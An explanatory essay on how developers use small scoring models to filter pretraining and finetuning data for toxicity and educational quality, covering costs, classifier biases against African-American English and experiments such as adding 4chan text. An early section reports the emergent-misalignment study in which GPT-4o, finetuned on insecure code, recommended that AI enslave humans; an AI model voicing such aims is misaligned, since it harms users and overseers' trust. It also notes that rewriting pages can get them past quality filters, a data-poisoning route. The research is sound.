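# Using small models to score training data for safety, quality and values

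## How a small model scores training data, and what the score should predict

The text a large language model trains on affects what it knows and how it behaves. Developers start with far more text than they want to use, and they often choose among it by running a much smaller model, the *scoring model*, over the whole collection. The scoring model gives each document a number, for toxicity or educational value, for example, and the developers drop, keep or repeat documents according to that number. The model that trains on the selected text is the *target model*. *Filtering* means removing all documents that score on the wrong side of a threshold before training starts.

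Training has two stages. During *pretraining*, a network whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) start out random learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly web text. Yandex, the Russian search company, used 17.5 trillion tokens for the model it describes in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). *Finetuning* is a much shorter second stage that uses chosen examples, typically requests paired with the answers a developer wants. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of examples at hundreds of thousands to millions.

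Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, holds 15 trillion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need more than 80,000 years to finish it. Most developers also can't afford to have a large model read a corpus that size. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimated that using a large model to label FineWeb-Edu, a subset with less than a tenth of those tokens, would cost about $46 million. Developers also can't train the target model on every possible selection of data and keep the best result. Twenty sources of text, each either included or left out, allow more than a million different datasets, and a single training run of the modest 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

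Finetuning sets are often small enough to inspect, but inspection may not reveal how they will change a model's behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers all contained security holes. As expected, the finetuned model wrote insecure code. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. It did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, where the original model never did. A careful reader of all 6,000 examples would have found the insecure code but nothing about AI enslaving humans. Broad bad behaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of flawed examples is called *emergent misalignment*.

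Outsiders cannot easily tell how widely developers filter for harm. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that the developers of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, among others, used toxicity classifiers. They list no filtering strategy for ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

### Four kinds of scoring model

Developers usually score web-scale text with a small classifier trained to imitate a larger model's ratings of a sample. Some classifiers work from the words alone. FastText, the best known of these, averages learned vectors for the words in a document and passes the average to a linear classifier. Others start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes building a Hindi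 language model, used a 32-billion-parameter model to rate 320,000 documents for educational usefulness and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on the ratings.

The copying can take several steps. *MoganBERT-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, first trained a classifier based on BERT, an older and fairly small text encoder, on a large model's ratings. The classifier handled about 96 documents a second, which was too slow, so fastText was then trained on about 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions. FastText handled about 8,880 documents a second and agreed with the BERT classifier on 94.4% of a fresh batch, but the BERT classifier had matched the large model's exact rating only 70.7% of the time. A large model's ratings can also differ from people's. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), human raters scored pages 0.77 points lower on a five-point scale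 than the labelling model did, though the pages were chosen because rephrasing them had changed the classifier's score a great deal.

A developer can also prompt a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. This needs no training, and the developer can change the target property by rewriting a paragraph. The rubric's wording matters a good deal. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports the best results from an additive rubric, in which the model goes through the criteria one at a time and builds up the score. The prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because the model would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. Running a capable model on every document takes a lot of compute, which is often feasible for a finetuning set. For a web corpus, developers mostly use the rubric to produce labels for a smaller model.

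A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes as input a language model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. It can often detect a property of the text from them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) trained a probe on the activations of a 224-million-parameter model, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and used it to filter pretraining documents. Probes can also score finetuning data for properties subtler than topic. *DataShield* (2026) uses a direction in activation space associated with complying with requests. For each example, it measures how much further along that direction the dataset's answer lies than the answer the model would have given by itself, and it removes the examples with the largest shift. These activations come from the model that the developer is about to finetune, so the scores don't have to transfer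 from a small model to a larger one.

The last kind is the *influence score*, which uses gradients. A gradient lists, for every parameter, how a small change would alter the model's error on a given piece of text. If the gradient of a training example points the same way as the gradient of some behaviour, training on the example should strengthen that behaviour at least a little. The score in *GradShield* (2026) approximates how leaving a single example out of finetuning would change a model's safety. This is closer than any rubric to what a developer cares about, because it estimates the effect of training on the text rather than judging the text alone. However, the estimate comes from one model at one point in training. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, that gradient rankings can change during training.

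### One document, from text to removal

To build FineWeb-Edu, its developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They then fitted a linear regression to predict those ratings from the embeddings of a small model, which they left unchanged. They used 410,000 of the ratings for fitting and kept 50,000 for checking.

For example, a page might advertise a hotel in Lisbon but include one good paragraph about the earthquake of 1755. The embedding model turns the page into a list of numbers. The regression multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results to get, say, 2.3. That rounds to 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the filter removes the whole page, including the paragraph about the earthquake. No person has read the page, and the 70-billion-parameter model has never processed it.

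Developers choose the threshold separately from the score. The FineWeb developers tried several thresholds and settled on 3 because it gave the best trade-off between performance on knowledge and reasoning exams and performance on other benchmarks. That threshold cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The scoring took 6,000 hours of H100 GPU time.

### Why scoring is cheap

A network uses each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so scoring D tokens with a model of n parameters takes about 2nD operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training a target model with N parameters on the same tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Scoring adds about 2nD / 6ND, or n / 3N, to the training compute. For a scoring model of 150 million parameters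 and a target of 7 billion, that is 0.15 / 21, or about 0.7%.

Practice can come close to this. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their most compute-intensive filter used 0.83% of the compute for training. They used a keyword list first, so the classifier didn't have to process most of the documents. About two thirds of the filter's compute went to a larger model that produced labels and synthetic text for training the classifier.

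The 0.7% figure assumes that the target model trains on everything the scoring model processes, which isn't true when the filter is strict. If developers score more than eleven tokens for each one they keep, as with FineWeb-Edu, the same 150-million-parameter scoring model would add about 8% to the compute for a single 7-billion-parameter training run. They only need to score a corpus once, though, and can train many models on the result.

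Gradient scores take more compute than scores based on prediction error. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) count word statistics as needing almost no compute, small embedding models as needing very little, a score from a language model's prediction error as one forward pass, and a gradient score as three. A gradient score from a model as large as the target therefore takes about as much compute as training on the data once, as *GradShield* also reports. For finetuning, Yin and Rush estimate that the target must be about 5 times larger than the scoring model before prediction-error scores save compute overall, and about 10 times larger for gradient scores. They judge scores by performance per unit of compute, but a developer who filters for safety can accept a score that saves no compute, provided they have enough to run it.

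Scoring a full corpus with a large model can take too much compute. Yandex found that its 8-billion-parameter classifier would need more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so it first filters the text with classifiers that need less compute and runs the large one on only about 5% of it. Yandex estimates that this cascade keeps about 95% of the relevant documents.

### What the score should predict

Anyone who filters training data with a small model relies on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first, *agreement*, is that the score matches the labels people would give the same text. The second, *effect*, is that acting on the score changes a trained model in the intended way. The third, *transfer*, is that the change also appears in a target model that is larger than, or different from, the one tested.

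Agreement is the easiest to measure. It is often measured by AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the score ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested two popular quality classifiers on hand-sorted documents and reported 0.65 for one and 0.52 for the other, FineWeb-Edu's. The second figure is barely above guessing, but this may reflect different targets, since the documents were sorted by Beam's idea of quality and FineWeb-Edu's classifier is meant to score educational value.

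AUROC summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds, but a filter uses only one. *DETER* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a classifier of medical documents. With the threshold set to select 5% of the corpus, 94% of the selected documents were medical, but these were only 51% of the medical documents in the test set, so a developer using the classifier to keep medical knowledge out of a model would have missed about half of them.

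When the labels are a ranking, the usual measure is *rank correlation*, which runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Without ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Swapping the top two of four documents gives 0.8. Beam's developers used rank correlation to compare classifiers with a reference ranking of roughly 100 documents, which a judge model had produced by comparing the documents in pairs.

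A small model's scores can agree with expert judgment and still fail to predict how the data will affect the finetuned model. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 conversations for finetuning a health assistant that should never recommend an overdose. A small model flags 200 conversations as mentioning a dose above the safe limit, and pharmacists confirm 198 of them, which is excellent agreement. But in 180 of the 200, the user proposes the dose and the assistant warns against it. The developer removes all 200, so the finetuned model sees hardly any warnings and approves dangerous doses more often than before. The score accurately detected mentions of unsafe doses, but those mentions were a poor guide to what the model would learn from the conversations.

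Yandex saw a similar result with real data. Its classifiers of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar classification scores on the same labels, but they ranked documents differently, especially those the larger one ranked highest. Adding those documents to the training corpus gave the most consistent benchmark gains. The smaller classifier had been discarding useful text, and its classification score did not reflect this.

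The only way to test whether a score predicts the data's effect on a model is to train on the data selected and compare the result with random selection. In a *removal test*, researchers train again without the highest-scored data and compare the result with a model that lost a random part of the same size. Random selection can be hard to beat. Ivison and colleagues found that many published methods for choosing finetuning data did worse than random selection when they had millions of examples to choose from. These tests can also take much more compute than the scoring. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, computing the influence scores took 190 GPU-hours. Training the study's 275 models, nearly all of them to check the scores, took about 5,700 hours on faster processors.

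Transfer is the least settled of the three. Xu and colleagues cite a method whose rankings carried over from a model of 1.3 billion parameters to one of 7 billion, but they judge the evidence across model sizes to be limited overall. They also define good data by its use to a particular model at a particular point in training, which gives no reason to expect a ranking to carry over unchanged. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models but occurred at a rate of about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. A removal test on a weak model would have made the insecure code look harmless, because there would have been almost no bad behaviour to remove.

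Small models can also help choose data through *proxy runs*, which are easy to confuse with scoring. A proxy run is a small training run on a dataset, meant to predict how a large run on the same data would turn out. Its results describe the dataset as a whole, so unlike a scoring model's per-document scores, they cannot show which documents were responsible. FineWeb-Edu involved both methods. Its developers scored the pages with the embedding-based classifier, then trained a model of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of the selected text and compared it with an equal run on ordinary FineWeb. That comparison is direct evidence of the selection's effect at 1.71 billion parameters, but only a prediction of its effect on a model a hundred times larger.

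## Toxicity classifiers on web text

Removing toxic pages from web text is the oldest use of scoring models for safety. The best-known classifier for this is Perspective, which Jigsaw and another Google team built to help websites moderate comments. Its definition of toxicity is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion".

Toxicity classifiers learn from people's judgements of online comments. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one on Civil Comments, a public collection of about 2 million comments. The training target was the fraction of annotators who called a comment toxic, so if three out of ten did, the target was 0.3. Perspective's score, also from 0 to 1, estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A page with one obvious insult can therefore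 score higher than a polite essay arguing that some ethnic group is inferior.

Perspective's documentation recommends filtering out text that scores above a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose, but the threshold alone is a poor guide to how much text will be removed. Welbl and colleagues removed 15% of C4, a large collection of web pages from 2019, with a threshold of 0.2. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed 39% of C4 with a laxer threshold of 0.3. Much of the difference probably comes from a list of banned words, which C4's makers had already used to filter the copy that Welbl and colleagues started from. Longpre and colleagues used a copy that hadn't been filtered with the list, and found that the list alone removes 21% of documents.

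Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes it as the de facto standard in its field. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun the experiments below with the same classifier. Exact replication was already doubtful, because Google could change the underlying model at any time. Jigsaw's training comments will outlast the service. Dolma, the corpus for the OLMo models, was filtered with a fastText classifier trained on them.

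### Whose text the classifiers flag

A toxicity classifier can learn to treat a dialect or a topic as a sign of toxicity. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace this to two faults in the training data. Many annotators don't know African-American English and mistake ordinary sentences in it for rudeness. Because a lot of abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are also disproportionately common in toxic comments. A classifier can reduce its error on this data by raising the toxicity score of any text that contains those words. Some quality filters also disfavour African-American English.

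Classifiers make other errors on text that doesn't resemble forum comments. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried a web-trained classifier on Common Corpus, a public-domain collection of mostly 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to texts with many capital letters and too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists also produce errors on old text. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

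Arnett and colleagues built a replacement, Celadon, by training a small classifier on about 640,000 passages that Llama 3.1 had rated from 0 to 3 for five kinds of harm. Celadon rates 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama takes 205. Celadon is 98.5% accurate on discrimination against disabled people, but a classifier that always answered 0 would do nearly as well, because about 98% of the training passages are rated 0 in that category. Accuracy weighted to correct for this is about 70%. People labelled only 15 passages to check Llama's ratings against. The team prefers to rewrite toxic passages or add warnings to them rather than delete them, but it did not train a language model on the resulting text.

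Different harm filters remove different sentences from ordinary web text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl, the web archive from which C4 comes, and compared the results for sentences that mention named people. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a classifier called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check caught 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those fastText flagged. The most frequent matches for one word list were about sex, while another list mostly matched terms connected with race and misogyny, although "married to" was among its top five. A quality classifier that selects text resembling Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, so it was no substitute for them.

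The filters also differed in whose mentions they removed. FastText removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men, while Perspective removed 0.13% and 0.11%. Many of the flags may have been correct, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. But filtering can leave a corpus with less text about women even if every label is right. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models on the filtered text, so they did not measure how much this affects a model.

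### What filtering did to the trained models

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of choosing pretraining data. They filtered C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, code and research papers. To filter for toxicity, they used Perspective with five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

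To measure toxic generation, they had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. To measure recognition of toxicity, they finetuned the models to detect hate speech and stereotypes and computed AUROC. They also finetuned the models to answer questions and tested them on a wide range of datasets. The table gives the results for C4. Its last two columns show percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

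| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
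| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | 49.6% | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter more than halved toxic generation, but it made the model worse at recognizing toxicity, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model for moderation. Question answering also got worse in all seven groups of tests, from Wikipedia to biomedicine. Results on the Pile were similar but weaker, with the strictest filter reducing toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts from 44.4% to 31.4%. On C4, the list of banned words reduced toxic generation about as much as Perspective with a threshold of 0.7, but it removed 21% of the documents, compared with 14% for Perspective.

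Longpre and colleagues point out that question answering may have got worse because the filtered models had less text to learn from. They didn't train a model on C4 with a random part of the same size removed, which would have settled this. The inverse filter is some evidence against their explanation, because it removed 8% of the documents and performance went up. A quality filter that removed more than half of C4 also raised question answering performance, by 0.7%. It made the model more toxic too, perhaps because text that resembles books scores high for quality and books contain a lot of profanity and sex. However, they trained only one model on each dataset, so changes below about 1% could be chance.

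Another problem is that Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the output. If Perspective wrongly rates a word as toxic, a model that has learned to avoid the word will get a better score without being any less offensive. Welbl and colleagues checked for this by having people rate the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of C4. With toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 87% to 41% according to Perspective. Human raters also found less toxicity, so the filter did make the output less toxic.

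Perspective became less reliable as the models improved. After strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were harmless according to human raters. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations with scores above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Perspective also gave the model's continuations higher toxicity scores when the prompts were tweets in African-American English than when they were in white-aligned English, while the raters found about the same low level of toxicity in both. At that point, a further drop in Perspective's score may not reflect a difference that readers would notice.

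The strict filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, about as bad as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters). Its predictions deteriorated more for African-American English than for white-aligned English, although African-American English made up only about 0.07% of the original C4 documents. The model had predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well before filtering, but was worse at those about women afterwards. Xu and colleagues had seen label errors harm a model in a similar way when they detoxified GPT-2, which had already finished pretraining. One method doubled its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but made it 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

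Developers can also apply a classifier to a model's output instead of its training data. Welbl and colleagues had their unfiltered model write up to four continuations and return the first that a second classifier passed as clean, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. With toxic prompts, this lowered the chance of a toxic result to 31%, less than the strictest training filter achieved, without retraining the model or discarding any training text.

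### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining text makes a model easier to detoxify later. They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

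They then used *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it writes. First they trained probes to find the attention heads (small components that pass information between positions in the text) whose activations best separated toxic from harmless text. Then they shifted the activations of the best 30 heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of unfinished sentences from the web. Perspective scored the output, here from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives prediction error on ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering reduced general ability.

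| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

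Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every steering strength. On ToxiGen, steered toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's.

Comparing the models at equal steering strength isn't quite fair, however, because medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. A better comparison is between models that lost about the same amount of ability. Medium steering left the 4chan model with a prediction error of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

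Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may lie close to those of unrelated concepts, and pushing against it will disturb them as well. They define the *entanglement* of feature i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

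where v_i is a vector of length 1 that points in the feature's direction. A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them. They tested the idea on a tiny network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable: at least one pair must have a value of √(8/44), about 0.43, or more. As they gave the network more examples of a rare feature, its entanglement fell towards the average of the other features, around 0.8.

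The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every attention head to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen texts. In the model trained with 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more heads had very high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. This supports the claim that the model represents toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't test entanglement, because probe accuracy measures how well toxic and harmless texts separate, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others. Li and colleagues also compared only the models with 0% and 25% 4chan text, whereas steering worked best with 10%. Without probe results for the mixtures in between, we can't tell whether better separation goes with better steering.

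Li and colleagues also saw a benefit when they finetuned the models in two standard ways. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the one with 10% 4chan. With ordinary finetuning on example answers, the difference was much smaller, 28.0 against 25.8. Prompting the models to avoid toxic content lowered the 4chan model's score to 24.8 but hardly affected the clean model's. They also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 automatically generated prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts, which could easily be chance.

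These results all come from models of one size, trained on little text by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Maini and others as evidence that toxic pretraining text can lead to safer models, and describes its own results as consistent with that. But its experiments varied documents about how AI systems behave, so they offer at most an analogy. Li and colleagues again used Perspective to score their models' output. They report no human ratings of the steered output, where Welbl and colleagues' results suggest Perspective would produce many false positives.

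The experiment also didn't use a scoring model to select documents. 4chan differs from C4 in style, slang and subject as well as toxicity, and the C4 pages that a filter would remove may be nothing like 4chan. Li and colleagues have given developers a good reason not to assume that less toxic text is always better, but they haven't shown that a developer should keep the particular pages that Perspective flags.

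### Models released without further training

The best argument for filtering is that the developer may have no control over what happens after pretraining. Li and colleagues' 4chan model was less toxic only after someone steered, finetuned or prompted it. If a developer publishes the weights of a base model, users may do none of these things. Without them, the 4chan model scored 46 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31 for the clean model. The developer also can't check the output of a model that runs on someone else's computer, so it can't use the method that worked best for Welbl and colleagues. Arnett and colleagues argue for these reasons that safety for open models has to start with the training data. They add that users have quickly undone the safety measures that came with released models.

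I find this convincing for people who use a model as they downloaded it, but much less so for people willing to finetune a model to make it abusive. O'Brien and colleagues found that variants of a model pretrained on text filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist finetuning attacks better than unfiltered models. Their own filter for text related to biological weapons did make models resistant. A plausible reason is that an attacker who wants dangerous knowledge has to supply the missing facts, while being offensive takes very little knowledge, and a modest number of examples may be enough to teach it.

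## Educational quality classifiers

Quality filters usually remove much more text than toxicity filters. The FineWeb-Edu classifier discarded about 91% of FineWeb's tokens, while the strictest toxicity filter Longpre and colleagues applied to C4 discarded 39% of its documents. A filter that removes nine tenths of a corpus will change a model in ways its developers did not intend, so it matters what the score measures.

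### From the rubric to the corpus

The FineWeb-Edu classifier imitates a large model's ratings, which follow a rubric, and each of these steps loses something.

The rubric gives a page one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising. The third point requires a coherent introduction to concepts from school curricula, and the fourth requires something like a textbook chapter in a clear, consistent style. The fifth goes only to outstanding teaching material for schoolchildren that is free of "complex content", so a graduate textbook on topology can't get all five points. No criterion concerns accuracy or harm, so a well-organized lesson built on a false premise can earn most of the points.

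Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated only pages from a single 2024 crawl. FineWeb combines 96 crawls going back to 2013, so the small classifier had no labelled examples from earlier crawls. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, the classifier's embedding model has 110 million parameters and takes in at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The score of a long article therefore depends on its opening.

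With the threshold at 3, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on held-out pages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of kept pages that Llama also rated 3 or higher) and recall (the share of pages Llama rated 3 or higher that the classifier kept). If precision and recall were equal, Llama would have rated 18 of every 100 kept pages below 3, and the classifier would have missed 18 of every 100 pages that Llama rated 3 or higher.

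### Why developers adopted it

Developers accepted these losses because of the benchmark results. In the comparison of 1.71-billion-parameter models, *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on the filtered data reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on that exam, needed about 300 billion.

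The gain was larger on ARC because the rubric asks for grade-school teaching material. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every selection method has a target of this kind, because researchers try several versions and keep the one that does best on benchmarks. On this view, "quality" mostly means usefulness for those benchmarks. The paper's method makes the target explicit by scoring web pages for their similarity to questions from the benchmarks' training sets, not their test sets. Models trained on the selected pages matched the accuracy of those trained on DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered dataset, with less than half the compute. But models aimed at a particular set of benchmarks lost some broader ability.

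The recipe is still widely used. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for phones, copies it, including the embedding model. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) treats FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as the starting points for work in other languages, including a dataset with a separate classifier for each of 20 languages.

Large developers increasingly keep the recipe but use their own definition of quality. Reflection, the company behind Beam, had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents by its own criteria and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier's rank correlation with Reflection's reference ranking was 0.88, compared with 0.37 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.02 for DCLM's. A high correlation is unsurprising because the classifier was trained on Reflection's own idea of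 quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides better evidence from training models on the ranked data. Models trained with Reflection's ranking needed about a quarter less compute than models trained with DCLM's to predict web text equally well.

### Style and subject

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested whether presentation alone can change a score. Qwen 2.5 72B, a large language model, rewrote 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia articles while preserving the information. The mean score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. Average scores increased in all 26 subject areas.

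Even an increase of 0.3 points moved about 5 to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, from below the threshold of 3 to above it. That is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

It is less clear whether these changes are errors. The rubric gives points for coherence and clear writing, so a tidier page should score somewhat higher. Other developers rewrite web text in Wikipedia style because they expect it to make better training data. The researchers did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so they don't know whether the newly admitted ones would help or hurt. They did show that an easy rewrite can get a page past the filter without adding any information, which matters if someone is trying to get a page into a training set.

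The classifier also shifts the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more text about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. The FineWeb developers measured the effect on trained models by computing the models' perplexity on many kinds of text. The table shows some of the results; lower numbers mean better prediction.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Change |
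|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Wikipedia, mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Incels forum | 18.3 | 20.8 | +14% |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| Tweets, African-American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

The filtered model is better at formal and academic writing and worse at nearly everything informal. It improved on scientific papers even though the rubric emphasized schoolchildren.

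### Discarding bad text or finding good text

Unlike FineWeb-Edu's classifier, DCLM's learns to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found that it does not select web pages resembling the reference set, although developers commonly assume it does.

They built such classifiers with several reference sets, used them to keep various shares of a large web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. With most reference sets, stricter filtering improved accuracy on the easier ARC questions. But as filtering became stricter, the models got better at predicting the reference set itself and then got worse, whereas they should have kept improving if the filter worked by finding similar text. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters left models worse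 at predicting the set than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of the document in the reference set and in the web corpus. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose that plain explanations make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked exam solutions make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the exam solutions rank higher, although plain explanations are ten times as typical of the reference set. A strict threshold keeps the exam solutions and drops the explanations.

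Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting one reference set into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The filter had in effect discarded the part of its own reference set that looked most like ordinary web text.

They also divided the web corpus into separate bands by score and trained a model on each. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5% of documents better than a model trained on those documents did. This is evidence against the idea that the highest-scored documents are the best training data, and it supports the researchers' advice to use quality filters to remove bad text rather than to extract a tiny "golden" subset.

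In another experiment, they used a classifier to select the top 20% of the corpus, then trained a second classifier with that subset as its reference set. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% got 53.8% on a benchmark, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set. This is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that filtering can beat the reference data, because the comparison is also between keeping 1% and keeping 20%, and stricter filtering had already helped models of this size. The result is also hard to reconcile with the advice against small subsets. If accuracy keeps rising long after the worst text is gone, the filter must also be making useful distinctions among decent documents.

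A reference set can also teach the classifier an irrelevant feature. One of the sets, OpenOrca, contains instructions and answers that are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short documents higher scores. The bias disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues matched the lengths of the web documents used to train the classifier to those in OpenOrca. A classifier with a different reference set didn't have this bias, so a developer needs to check for it with each reference set. This result doesn't apply directly to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from ratings and has no reference set.

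### African American Language

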